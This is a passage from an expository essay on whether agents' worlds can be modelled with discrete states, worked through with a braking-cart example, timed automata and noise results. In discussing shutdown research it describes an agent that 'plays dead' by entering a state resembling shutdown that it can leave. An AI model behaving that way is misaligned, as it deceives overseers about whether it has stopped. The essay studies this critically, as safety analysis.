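# Can an agent's world be modelled with discrete states? The discretisation assumption and continuous physical systems

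## Discrete and continuous states in models of agents

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A warehouse robot is an agent, and so is a program that plays chess. Proving something about an agent requires a mathematical model of the agent and the world it acts in. Many of these models treat the world as a set of separate states, like the positions in a game of chess. But at the scale that matters to a robot, physical quantities such as position, speed, temperature and time vary continuously, and between any two positions of a robot's arm there is always another.

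The discretisation assumption is the premise that this mismatch does no harm. Authors usually adopt it in a sentence or two. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) also treats it briefly, but gives a reason for it and makes a claim about how widely it applies, both of which can be examined.

### States, policies and Markov decision processes

A state is a full description of the agent and its environment at one moment, limited to the details the modeller chooses to include. For a cart on a straight track, the state may consist of only its position x in metres and its speed v in metres per second. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) presents a safety layer for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine with broad human-level abilities. In that paper, the state covers the whole world, including the mental state of the people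 in it. The state space is the set of all states that a model allows, which for the cart is the set of all pairs (x, v).

A state space can be finite, countably infinite or continuous. Chess has a finite but enormous state space. A countably infinite state space, such as the readings of a counter that never resets, has infinitely many states, but one can number them 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. A continuous state space, such as all the points between 0 and 10 metres, has too many states to number this way. Finite and countably infinite state spaces are both called discrete.

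A state space can be bounded and still continuous. A ten-metre track, for example, has uncountably many positions between its two ends. *EigenSafe* (2025), a paper on judging the safety of robot controllers, describes physical robots as having states bounded by joint limits and a finite workspace, and motion that is generally continuous under classical mechanics.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Brake whenever x exceeds 5" is a policy for the cart. The usual setting for policies is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Holtman writes as (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the state space and A the set of actions. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that the world enters state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. R assigns a number, the reward, to each step from one state to the next, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0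 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent aims to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, and an optimal policy achieves this maximum. "Markov" means that the probabilities in P depend only on the present state and action.

When the state set S and action set A are finite, the transition probabilities P form a table. Fifty states and two actions make a hundred rows of fifty probabilities each, which a computer can go through one by one. Continuous states cannot be listed in a table, so integrals replace sums. The probability of landing on any one exact state is typically zero, so even "the most probable next state" has to be defined carefully.

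### A cart and a wall

Suppose that a wall stands at 10 m and that the cart's brakes slow it by 1 m/s². From speed v the cart needs v seconds to stop, and its average speed on the way is v/2, so it covers v²/2 metres. It therefore stops at

x + v²/2

and it misses the wall if this number is below 10.

Discretisation means replacing a continuous range of states, times or actions with separate values. For the cart, one can divide the state space into cells of 1 m by 1 m/s and treat each cell as a single state, represented by its centre. The cell with x between 6 and 7 m and v between 2 and 3 m/s has its centre at (6.5 m, 2.5 m/s). From there, a fully braking cart stops at 6.5 + 3.125 = 9.625 m, short of the wall. But the state (6.9 m, 2.9 m/s) belongs to the same cell, and from there the cart could not stop before 6.9 + 4.205 m, or about 11.1 m, so it hits the wall at roughly 1.5 m/s.

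The problem extends beyond one corner of the cell. The curve x + v²/2 = 10 runs through the middle of the cell, and about 36% of the cell's area lies on the unsafe side. Classifying the whole cell by its centre would wrongly label the states in that area as safe.

### States, times, actions and stored numbers

The cart's cells discretise its states, but separate values can replace a continuous range elsewhere too. The University of Basel lecture slides *Environments and Problem Solving Methods* apply the distinction between discrete and continuous separately to the state of the environment, actions, observations and time. A digital machine also stores the numbers in its memory as discrete values. These choices are largely independent, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

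Time is the easiest to separate from the rest. Poole and Mackworth explain in the textbook section *Discrete, Continuous, and Hybrid* that discrete time has only finitely many steps between any two moments, such as one step every hundredth of a second. The sampling interval is the gap between two successive readings or decisions. Suppose the cart is at x = 6.9 with v = 2.4, where prompt braking stops it at 9.78 m. If its controller takes a reading every 0.1 seconds and has just missed the moment to brake, the cart rolls another 0.24 m before braking. It would then stop only at 10.02 m, so it touches the wall even though nobody has rounded its position or speed.

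Whether an agent's actions are discrete or continuous depends on its design. A brake with two settings, off and full, has a discrete set of actions, while a pedal that can be pressed to any depth has a continuous one. A cart whose position varies continuously can have either.

A digital computer has to discretise the numbers it stores, but it usually does so very finely. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, positions between 4 and 8 metres are spaced about half a thousandth of a millimetre apart. That gives some two million distinct values per metre, compared with one for the cells above. A digital controller therefore has to discretise the cart's position, but being digital doesn't require it to use cells a metre wide. The designer chose that width, probably to keep the table small.

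### Garcia's assumption

Garcia models the environment as a set of physical and digital objects, including the agent, with various properties. A state is a specific combination of values of those properties. He grants that many real-world properties are continuous, but he models states as discrete because any digitally implemented agent must, at some level, work with discretised versions of all the properties of interest. He therefore says of discreteness, "we believe this can be assumed without loss of generality". He adds that discrete states will at least suffice for the ideas in his paper, and that later work can extend the model if the assumption fails.

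An "oblivious agent" has a utility function (the rule by which it scores states) that includes a hidden component, which the agent can use but cannot inspect, and a penalty for knowing anything about that component. Garcia argues that because such an agent learns about its hidden goal whenever people correct it, it will work out what its designers intend and act on that to avoid correction.

Mathematicians use "without loss of generality" fairly strictly. They prove one case, and every other case reduces to it by a step too easy to need writing down. For instance, a proof about two numbers may assume that the first is smaller, since otherwise their names could be swapped. Garcia gives no such step from continuous states to discrete ones. He offers a consideration about computers and a statement of belief, though his honesty in writing "we believe" should count in his favour. The fallback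 claim is much more modest, since it covers only the formulas of a single paper, and it could easily be true even if the general claim is false.

Garcia's state space can also be infinite. He writes it as S = {s₀, s₁, …, sₙ}, which looks like a finite list, but notes that S is infinite if even one property is unbounded, such as the reading on an odometer that counts whole metres forever. Near the end of the paper, he treats the real world as an environment of this kind, one that has infinitely many states and is only partly observable. A theorem that requires a finite state space therefore doesn't automatically apply to his model, even though the states are discrete. And since a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ configurations, S must describe the world rather than the contents of the agent's memory, although his reason for making S discrete was a fact about the machine.

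### Other uses of the assumption

Garcia's discretisation assumption is common. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, an idealised agent that is meant to be optimal in any computable environment but that no computer could run. The agent and its environment take turns in numbered cycles, so time is discrete. Hutter also assumes that the sets of possible perceptions and actions are finite, that the number of cycles is finite, and that rewards have an upper limit.

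Hutter assumes finitely many perceptions and actions to avoid tedious questions of convergence and existence, not for reasons of hardware. With finitely many perceptions and bounded rewards, expected values exist. With finitely many actions, a best action always exists, but with infinitely many there may be none. Suppose the cart starts at x = 5 with v = 2, and earns more the later it brakes but nothing if it touches the wall. Any delay under 1.5 seconds is safe. For each such delay, a slightly longer one is also safe and earns more, so no best delay exists. Hutter adds that many of his theorems can still hold under weaker assumptions. This is more careful than saying "without loss of generality", because it leaves open which theorems those are.

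Hutter's finite sets are large. For an agent with a video camera, he suggests something like 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pairs of action and perception and a lifetime of 2³² cycles, so almost nothing happens twice. The sets contain signals passed between the agent and the world, and the states in his model are complete histories of those signals. He requires the environment to follow some computable probability distribution but makes no other assumption about what it consists of.

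Work on the safety of robots and vehicles takes the more common approach of dividing physical space into discrete states. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) builds "shields", components that keep a car's driving program from taking unsafe actions near pedestrians. The sensors report positions and velocities as continuous quantities, but the shield requires a finite MDP, so the paper discretises the states, then the actions, and fixes a time step. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), on robots that explore unfamiliar surroundings, includes a formulation for a finite, discrete state space in which an algorithm grows the set of safe states by repeated expansion and refinement. A finite space is attractive because the algorithm can check the states one at a time.

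*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the drawback of discretisation more openly than most papers. Its discussion section states that most real-world tasks take place in continuous space and that discretisation is one common way to apply discrete algorithms to them, but that the number of states can explode when the task needs fine cells.

### Three questions inside one assumption

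Garcia's sentence runs together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Is the agent's own representation of the world discrete?
2. May a model treat the world itself as discrete?
3. Does a safety result proved on the discrete model hold for the continuous system?

Garcia is right that the answer to the first question is yes for a digital agent, but his reason supports only that conclusion.

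Holtman's paper distinguishes the agent's representation from the world. Its learning agent has finite storage, by default too small to hold an exhaustive description of the state of its environment. The agent instead stores an estimate made of finitely many components, each with a finite set of possible values. One component might be the position of a gripper's tip, stored as three 32-bit numbers, which allow at most 2⁹⁶ positions. The gripper itself is part of the world, whose state the agent's numbers only estimate.

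Garcia makes a similar distinction but does not fully maintain it. His agent examines a limited set of states S′, as far as its knowledge and resources allow, but S′ is a subset of S, so each state the agent considers is also a state of the world. This is wrong if the world is continuous, because a stored position then stands for a small region of world states, and it matters whether all the states in that region behave alike.

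Discrete states can sometimes model a continuous space well enough. *Discrete and Continuous Search Spaces*, a set of teaching notes from Middlesex University, gives the example of a hedge maze in a park. The maze is a continuous space, but one can divide it into sections, note which sections connect, and search them for a route. The walker's exact position within a section doesn't matter, because she can reach all its exits from anywhere in it.

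For the cart, the current cell and the action together do not determine the next cell. If the cart starts at (6.1, 2.1), in the cell from before, and brakes for one second, it arrives at (7.7, 1.1). If it starts at (6.9, 2.9), in the same cell, and brakes for one second, it arrives at (9.3, 1.9), two cells further on. A modeller can put probabilities on the possible next cells, but the right probabilities depend on where in the cell the cart tends to be, which the discrete model does not record. *World model*, an entry in a wiki on the theory of agents, treats an agent's model as an approximation and says that any useful definition of one will probably include an error parameter, such as a number ε > 0. That seems right, since the quality of a discrete model of a continuous world is a matter of degree and depends on the model's purpose.

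Whether the discretisation is adequate depends on its purpose. In the cell above, the cart stops in time from nearly two thirds of the states. That could be enough for a planner that needs only a rough estimate of how far the cart will get, but a proof of safety has to cover the remaining states too. A digital controller doesn't solve this problem, since it may store the cart's position to within a thousandth of a millimetre but still look up whether that position is "safe" in a table with cells a metre wide.

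Holtman writes that any mathematical proof is a proof "inside a model only", and names two ways to narrow the gap between the model and reality. One is to make the model more realistic. The other is to bring reality closer to the model, as bridge builders do when they make a beam several times stronger than the calculation requires. The same gap exists for theorems about whether an agent will let people shut it down, whenever their proofs assume finitely many states.

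*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) gives a clear example of how to connect discrete models with continuous physical systems, because it discretises as little as possible. It studies neural networks that control physical machines. The controllers run on digital computers, so Song and colleagues discretise time, but they leave the states as vectors of real numbers. Modelling a digital agent therefore does not require a discrete state space.

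One way to prove that a system is safe is to find a forward-invariant set, a region that the system never leaves once it starts inside. A proof for the sampled system shows only that every reading falls in the region, so the proof for the continuous system also needs a bound on how far the system can move between readings. The continuous system is safe if the region, enlarged by that bound, contains no unsafe state. For example, a cart that never exceeds 3 m/s and takes a reading every 0.1 seconds can move at most 0.3 m between readings. If the cart must stay below 10 m, it is enough to prove that every reading lies below 9.7 m. Proving only that every reading lies below 10 m would not rule out the cart passing that limit between readings.

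Song and colleagues note that for many everyday physical systems the bound approaches zero as the sampling interval shrinks, and that with a short enough interval one can "empirically" leave it out. That may be sensible engineering, but the proof then covers only the readings.

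## The case that discrete states lose nothing

Garcia supports his assumption with one remark about digital hardware. A defender of discrete states can give a much stronger argument, starting by making that remark precise.

### Finite sensors, memory and commands

Suppose the cart measures its position with a 12-bit sensor and its speed with a 10-bit sensor. The position sensor divides the ten-metre track into 4,096 readings about 2.4 mm apart, and the speed sensor divides the range from 0 to 4 m/s into 1,024 readings about 4 mm/s apart. Together they allow 2²² pairs of readings, or roughly 4.2 million. If the only commands are "brake" and "coast", and the controller has no memory, its whole policy is a list of 4.2 million entries, each containing one of the two commands. Adding m bits of memory makes the list 2ᵐ times longer, and each entry must also give the next contents of the memory,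 but the list stays finite.

If two states of the world produce the same readings while the memory holds the same contents, the controller gives the same command in both, because nothing inside it differs. A model that treats those states as one therefore still predicts every command correctly. This argument improves on Garcia's version because it also determines where the cell boundaries lie.

The same reasoning covers agents that are unsure which state they are in. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will still accept it in a similar one. It discusses an agent that sees only part of its world and keeps a probability distribution over the states it might be in. These distributions form a continuous space even if there are finitely many states, because a probability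 can take any value between 0 and 1. But an agent with finite memory can store only finitely many distributions, so its beliefs are also discrete.

However, the world keeps changing between readings, and how it changes depends on its exact state. Carts that share a pair of readings near 2.4 m/s can differ by 2.4 mm in position and by about 4 mm/s in speed. The speed difference changes the braking distance by about 9 mm, so if the carts all brake at once, their stopping points spread over about 12 mm. If the wall is within that stretch, some carts hit it and others don't, even though the controller did the same thing every time.

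Still, 12 mm is small compared with the spread in the earlier example, where a braking cart that started in a cell of 1 m by 1 m/s could stop anywhere between 8 and 11.5 m if no wall were there. The finite-interface argument therefore supports cells the size of the sensor readings, with a margin for the spread, but not coarser ones. Even a small spread can still matter over many steps. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines its subject as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. In such a loop, each command changes the world and so affects the next reading, and a difference that is too small to detect at first may become detectable later.

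Some agents also fall outside the premise. Analogue computers represent numbers as voltages, which can take any value within a range. Neuromorphic hardware imitates the nerve cells of animals, which signal through the timing of electrical pulses. Neither these machines nor animals have an obvious finite list of memory contents. Analogue machines are of practical interest, since Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) say analogue computing promises groundbreaking gains in energy efficiency. They also say it inevitably brings noise and inaccurate calculations, and this noise gives the defender of discrete states a second argument.

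### What noise leaves of a continuous state

A real number has infinitely many digits, so a noiseless analogue machine could in principle store unlimited information in a single voltage. Noise destroys all but the first few digits. Maass and Orponen (1998) formalised this observation as a theorem in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*.

In Maass and Orponen's model, the state p of an analogue machine is a point in a bounded region of d-dimensional space, for instance the voltages of d circuits. At each step the machine reads an input symbol a and moves to a new state s(p, a). Noise then shifts it to a random state q, with probability density z(s(p, a), q). When the input ends, the machine answers "yes" if its state is in a designated set. For every input, it must give the right answer with probability at least ½ + ρ, where ρ is a fixed positive number. Maass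 and Orponen prove that, however small the noise is, a finite automaton, which has finitely many states and reads its input one symbol at a time, can recognise whatever such an analogue machine can.

In rough outline, smooth noise makes the probability density of the machine's state smooth too, to a degree that depends only on the noise. Within a bounded region, only finitely many such densities can all differ from one another by more than a given amount. If two input histories lead to nearly the same density, no later input can make the machine reliably output "yes" after one and "no" after the other, because further steps never increase the difference between two densities and reliable outputs need a difference of at least 2ρ. All possible histories therefore fall into finitely many classes, which serve as the states of the automaton.

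The theorem assumes a bounded state space, time that advances in steps, and a yes-or-no output. It also assumes noise at every step, with a density that varies smoothly except for jumps between finitely many pieces of the space. Maass and Orponen show that these assumptions cover analogue neural networks, networks of noisy spiking neurons and analogue networks joined to a digital register, which answers much of the objection about neuromorphic agents. They also prove a partial converse. For any task that a finite automaton can perform on binary strings, some analogue network performs it without error, as long as the noise never exceeds a certain size. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, and Maass and Sontag reported in 1999, in a paper listed in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), that analogue networks with Gaussian noise cannot even match every finite automaton.

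How much can a noisy physical system remember? Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, a later version of a 2015 letter, define its memory as the greatest amount of information that can pass from one step to the next:

M = max I(Xₜ; Xₜ₊₁)

Here Xₜ is the state at step t, I is Shannon's mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another), and the maximum is over all probability distributions of Xₜ. A system with N states has a memory of at most log₂ N bits. For a point on an interval of length 1, the mutual information equals H(Xₜ₊₁) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ), where the entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is at most log₂ 1 = 0. With noise of size ε, the second is roughly log₂ ε, so the memory is about log₂(1/ε) bits. If random disturbances shift the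 cart by about 1 mm per step on its ten-metre track, ε is 1/10,000, and the cart's position carries only about 13 bits from one step to the next.

Braverman and colleagues also postulate a general law, the space-bounded Church–Turing thesis, which says that a physical system with s bits of memory can perform only computations that a computer could do with storage polynomial in s (roughly, at most some fixed power of s), however long the system runs. The thesis is a conjecture about physics, which their theorems support but do not prove. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (Braverman, Rojas and Schneider, 2015) contains the sharpest of these theorems. It assumes a bounded domain, time in steps, Gaussian noise of size ε, and a rule of motion that is smooth and easy to compute. A computer can then compute the system's long-run distribution of states with storage polynomial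 in log(1/ε), plus a very small allowance for the precision of the answer. No algorithm can use less storage, except possibly by lowering the power in that polynomial.

The noise argument depends on the domain being bounded. Braverman and colleagues mention a known system on an unbounded domain that can carry out any computation despite noise, because infinitely many of its states remain distinguishable. Garcia explicitly allows unbounded properties, so the argument may not apply to his state space.

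Even on a bounded domain, these results don't justify modelling a system with a grid of discrete states. Maass and Orponen's theorem requires the right answer to be more probable than the wrong one by a fixed margin for every input. A cart heading for a wall may not meet this condition, because its probability of collision can rise smoothly from 0 to 1 as its starting speed increases. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe speeds, a safety proof has to cover these intermediate probabilities.

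Noise also makes states hard to distinguish only when they are about as close together as the noise is large. A disturbance of 1 mm makes two positions half a millimetre apart nearly indistinguishable one step later, but positions at 6.1 m and 6.9 m remain as easy to tell apart as before. The algorithm of Braverman and colleagues cuts the interval into pieces about ε wide, the scale of the noise, and stores a polynomial with many terms on each piece, where a simple grid would store one number.

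### An exact reduction for clocks

For one class of continuous systems, a finite model answers certain questions without error. *A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) introduced machines with finitely many modes, or locations, and finitely many real-valued clocks. All the clocks run at the same rate (Bouyer, Fahrenberg and colleagues, *Model Checking Real-Time Systems*). A switch between locations can require clocks to satisfy conditions such as x < 3 or y = 1, and can reset clocks to zero. Such a machine can model a communication channel that delivers every message between 3 and 5 time units after receiving it.

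The clocks have uncountably many possible values. Alur and Dill could have rounded time to a fixed unit, but they point out that choosing the unit in advance limits the accuracy of the model. They kept the real-valued times and grouped together the clock values that lead to the same possible sequences of events. The groups are called regions, and the construction goes as follows:

1. Multiply all the constants in the conditions by a common denominator, so that they become whole numbers.
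2. For each clock, record the whole-number part of its value, up to the largest constant in the conditions. Beyond that constant, record only that the clock has passed it. If no condition mentions a number above 1, then 1.5 and 150 are equivalent.
3. Record whether each clock that has not passed the largest constant stands exactly on a whole number, since a condition such as x = 1 holds at that instant and fails immediately afterwards.
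4. Record the order of these clocks' fractional parts, including ties. The clock with the largest fractional part will be the first to reach its next whole number.
5. Treat all clock values with the same record as one region, and let each state of the finite model consist of a location and a region.
6. Connect these states by two kinds of move. Either time passes until the clocks enter the next region, or the automaton makes a switch that the present region permits, which may reset some clocks.

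Step 4 is the one an ordinary grid would miss. If x = 0.3 and y = 0.8, then y reaches 1 after 0.2 time units, when x is 0.5, so a switch that requires y = 1 and x < 1 is possible. If instead x = 0.8 and y = 0.3, then x is 1.5 by the time y reaches 1, and the switch is impossible. Both starting points lie in the same unit square, so the square has to be split along its diagonal. With two clocks and a largest constant of 1, the construction produces 18 regions: 4 points, 9 lines and 5 areas.

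The clock values (0.3, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.2) belong to the same region. From the second, y takes 0.8 time units to reach 1, four times as long as from the first. But if no clock is reset, both pass through the same regions in the same order and permit the same switches on the way. A location is therefore reachable in the timed automaton exactly when it is reachable in the finite model. The finite model also gives every possible order of events, though it discards their exact times.

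"Without loss of generality" would be fair here, because Alur and Dill supply the step from continuous to discrete that Garcia leaves out. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks, but they show that reachability is just as hard, in the standard worst-case sense, when time comes in whole units. The reduction does not settle every question, because Alur and Dill also prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary timed automaton accepts every possible timed sequence of events. Their proof relies on the fact that any number of events can fit into one unit of continuous time.

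The construction works because all clocks advance at the same rate. Between resets, the difference between two clocks stays constant, so on a graph of one clock against the other, every path rises at 45 degrees. The region boundaries are horizontal, vertical and 45-degree diagonal lines. A path never crosses a diagonal boundary, and the order of the clocks' fractional parts determines which of the other boundaries it meets next. A reset sends all the points of one region into the same new region.

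The cart's position, by contrast, changes at a rate that depends on its speed, so its paths curve and carts that start in the same cell can move into different ones. Splitting the cell separates them, but the new boundary may require splits in neighbouring cells, and the splitting may never end. No general method can avoid this. Braverman and colleagues note that many classes of dynamical systems can simulate any computer program, which makes even simple questions about their long-run behaviour undecidable.

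Some systems still have exact reductions. While the cart brakes at full force, x + v²/2 stays constant, so the curve x + v²/2 = 10 divides the state space into two cells, one from which a braking cart stops in time and one from which it doesn't. This two-state model is exact, even though the grid with many more cells was wrong. But drawing the curve requires solving the cart's equations of motion first.

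### Whether physics is discrete

A more ambitious defender can argue that the world itself has finitely many states. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued from the thermodynamics of black holes that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. For a 10 kg cart inside a sphere with a radius of half a metre, counting the cart's mass as energy, the Bekenstein bound is about 1.3 × 10⁴⁴ bits. That is an enormous amount of information, but it is finite.

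A quantum system with finitely many distinguishable states can still have infinitely many states. If it has two distinguishable states, for example, it can also be in any weighted combination of them, and the weights vary continuously. Sean Carroll's *Completely Discretized, Finite Quantum Mechanics* (2023) proposes a way to remove this continuity. Carroll starts with a universe whose quantum state space has finitely many dimensions, so only finitely many of its states are perfectly distinguishable from one another. If its energy levels are suitably related, for instance all whole multiples of one unit, the universe returns to its initial state after a fixed period. If continuous time is then replaced with equal steps that divide up the period, the universe visits only finitely many states. Carroll offers this as a plausible model of the real world and acknowledges that cosmology poses its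 biggest challenges.

David Tong made the case for continuity in *The Unquantum Quantum* (2012). He argued that the whole numbers in quantum physics emerge from equations about continuous quantities. For example, the energy levels of a hydrogen atom are discrete, but the equation that produces them does not assume discreteness. Tong also pointed out that nobody knew how to formulate the whole Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, on a discrete lattice of points. Braverman and colleagues see considerations on both sides. They cite a quantum lower limit on the time a device needs for one logical operation, but say it is unclear whether the finite state spaces of computers suffice to simulate every natural process with arbitrary accuracy.

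Physicists have not settled whether nature has a finest level of description, but a modeller can choose a grid without knowing the answer. Many physicists expect the ordinary notion of distance to fail at the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m, and a cell one metre wide is about 6 × 10³⁴ times as long. Even if nature had a finest level, the states (6.1, 2.1) and (6.9, 2.9) would differ at that level, and a braking cart would still miss the wall from one and hit it from the other. Similarly, chess has finitely many positions, but a model that merged all positions with the same number of pieces would be useless for predicting the winner.

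If physical systems have only finitely many states, that could help with a theorem that requires a finite number of states, however large, but much less with one whose guarantee weakens as the number grows.

### Good enough in practice

Gunter and colleagues' case is probably the most persuasive, and it is more modest than Garcia's because they state their conclusions as expectations. They model agents with Markov decision processes that contain shutdown states, and they note that their model cannot handle infinite state spaces or continuous time, among other limitations. They still expect the discrete setting to suffice for most applications, because it is much simpler to compute with and to think about. For a continuous environment, they suggest a sufficiently fine discrete approximation. They also expect their results to generalise to suitably defined continuous models, and they point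 to existing mathematical tools for the case of near-optimal policies.

Their main practical point is that many processes can be modelled reasonably well without the underlying continuous physics. They give the example of using diplomacy games to model real diplomacy, where tracking individual atoms would make no useful difference. Language models are another favourable case. A language model receives and produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so its inputs are already discrete, and a limit on length makes the number of possible inputs finite. But if the model controls a cart, the cart still moves continuously.

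Gunter and colleagues would represent an agent that keeps learning after deployment by including the adjustable numbers of its neural network in the state, which multiplies the number of states. They write that n such numbers of 16 bits each split every original state into 16ⁿ new ones, but the correct factor is 65,536ⁿ, because a 16-bit number has 2¹⁶ possible values. They add that the agent may never reach the vast majority of these states. Some cases will still need a very large number of states, and they concede that proving an agent near-optimal will then be extraordinarily difficult in all but the most constrained settings.

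A tester can apply the theorem to a language model without examining every state, which is an advantage over a method that has to list them all. The tester runs the model many times in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and measures how often and how quickly it shuts down. These measurements are enough when combined with a limit on how sharply the model's output can change with its input.

The weak point is still the phrase "sufficiently fine", as an example in the same paper shows. Gunter and colleagues describe an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. They show that an arbitrarily small change to the model can create such a state and make an otherwise safe agent unsafe. If a discretisation puts this state and a true shutdown state in one cell and treats that cell as shutdown, the discrete model will classify the agent as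 shut down even though it can start moving again.

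## The case that discretisation can hide dangerous behaviour

If one cell contains both true shutdown and a state that only resembles it, studying the discrete model cannot reveal the difference. One such case refutes the general claim that discrete states lose nothing, though it doesn't show that discrete models are usually unsafe. A discrete model can miss harm that arises inside a cell, between two readings, over a long run, or from the rounding of stored numbers.

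### Inside a cell

Suppose a modeller works out each cell's successor by following only its centre. From the centre of the cart's earlier cell, (6.5 m, 2.5 m/s), one second of braking takes the cart to (8.5, 1.5) and another takes it to (9.5, 0.5), after which it stops short of the wall. All three points are cell centres, so the table of successors reproduces this run exactly. A program could follow every braking path in the table from this cell and correctly report that none reaches the wall. But a real cart that brakes from (6.9, 2.9), in the same cell, hits the wall.

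The table is wrong because it leaves out transitions. After one second of braking, carts that started in this cell can be anywhere between 7.5 and 9.5 m. That range spans three cells, but the table includes only the middle one. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) lists omitting possible transitions among four typical errors of inexperienced model-builders. A conservative abstraction would include all three transitions, and perhaps some that no real cart can make.

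A modeller could instead give each possible successor a probability, which turns the table into an MDP. But grouping continuous states into cells can destroy the Markov property that an MDP requires, even when the underlying motion has it.

Suppose the cart coasts at exactly 0.5 m/s through cells 1 m long, and its controller takes one reading per second. The cart is in each cell for two readings. At the first, it is in the near half and will still be in the cell a second later, and at the second, it is in the far half and about to leave. The sequence of cells has therefore lost the Markov property, because predicting whether the cart will stay or leave requires the previous cell as well as the present one.

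If the modeller doesn't know where in the cell the cart starts, the natural choice is to give staying and leaving a probability of ½ each. These probabilities are correct on average for any single step. But in eight seconds the real cart always moves 4 m, which is exactly four cells. In the model, the number of cells it advances is distributed like the number of heads in eight fair coin tosses, so the probability that it advances four cells is only 70/256, or about 27%. If a pedestrian will be standing in that fourth cell eight seconds from now, the model assigns a probability of 27% to an encounter that is certain.

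Adding the previous cell to the state would fix this example, as would using cells half a metre long. Both fixes depend on the speed being exactly 0.5 m/s. At 0.45 m/s, the cart sometimes stays in a cell for a third reading, so the previous cell no longer determines when the cart will leave.

### Between two readings

A late reading can cause a collision even if the model records position and speed exactly, and a longer sampling interval makes this worse. A cart at 6.5 m moving at 2.5 m/s stops at 9.625 m if it brakes at once. This is 0.375 m short of the wall, which allows a delay of 0.15 seconds at that speed. With readings every half second, the cart may roll another 1.25 m before it brakes. It would then need until 10.875 m to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

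Sometimes the harm begins and ends between readings. Suppose a footpath crosses the track between 4.5 and 5.5 m, and the cart passes at 3 m/s. Readings half a second apart might put the cart at 4.2 m and then at 5.7 m, so no reading shows it on the footpath even though it drove across.

A verifier can try to record what happens during each interval as well as at its ends. Pruekprasert and Eberhart (2025), in *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems*, do this for specifications about the order of events, such as "the cart stays off the footpath until the gate opens". They cut time into intervals of equal length and give each basic statement, such as "the cart is on the footpath", one of four labels per interval:

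- A, if the statement holds throughout the interval.
- Z, if it holds at the start and then stops holding.
- E, if it begins to hold during the interval and still holds at the end.
- N, if it holds at no time in the interval.

None of these labels fits the cart that crosses the footpath between readings, because the statement is false at both ends of the interval and true in the middle. Pruekprasert and Eberhart exclude such cases by assuming that at most one statement changes within an interval, and that it does not change back. They considered adding labels for the excluded patterns, but then the label of a compound statement would no longer follow from the labels of its parts. They say it is unclear how to build a sound method without that property.

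Somebody therefore has to show separately that the real system satisfies the assumption. Keeping two statements from changing in the same interval is fairly easy if the system has a top speed and the boundaries of their regions lie some distance apart, because a short enough interval leaves no time to travel from one boundary to the other. A speed limit doesn't stop a single statement from changing twice, since a cart at the edge of the footpath could roll onto it and back very quickly. To rule out such a quick return, Pruekprasert and Eberhart suggest finding a function that changes steadily in one direction once the system leaves a region. They also say that what happens between two instants can be arbitrarily complex, so any finite set of patterns loses some information.

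That loss can still be small, and a designer can sometimes calculate it. Banach, Zhu and colleagues (2011), in *Formalising the Continuous/Discrete Modeling Step*, do so for a train that starts at speed V and brakes harder and harder, with a deceleration proportional to the time since braking began. If it stops after a time T, it has covered ⅔VT. A digital controller divides T into N equal periods and holds the brakes at a constant setting during each one. With the rate of braking adjusted so that the train still stops at time T, the distance becomes

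⅔VT (1 − 1/(4N))

A train that takes 60 seconds to stop from 30 m/s travels 1,200 m under the continuous plan. With a controller that adjusts the brakes once a second, the train stops 5 m earlier, which is harmless if the danger lies ahead.

Without the adjustment, the controller would keep the original rate of braking and hold, during each period, the setting that was right at its start. It would always brake a little less than planned, and at time T the train would still be moving at V/N, or 0.5 m/s. With constant deceleration, holding the setting would make no difference, so Banach and colleagues chose a train that brakes progressively harder. The cart's full brake gives constant deceleration, so its controller loses safety only by braking late.

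### Over a long run

In chaotic systems, small differences grow exponentially, so even a very fine discretisation can eventually produce completely different behaviour. The standard small example is the doubling map, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part:

x → 2x mod 1

The doubling map doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so starting from 0.3 it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. In binary, each step shifts the digits one place left and drops the one that crosses the point. A number with 53 binary digits after the point therefore reaches exactly 0 within 53 steps and stays there. A typical real number never settles, because its digits continue forever without repeating. In the long run, it spends equal time in intervals of equal length.

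Suppose the system is in danger whenever x is at least ½. From a typical starting point, it is in danger half the time in the long run. The 53-digit model has about 9 × 10¹⁵ states, far more than any table of cells for the cart, yet it predicts that the danger ends after at most 53 steps.

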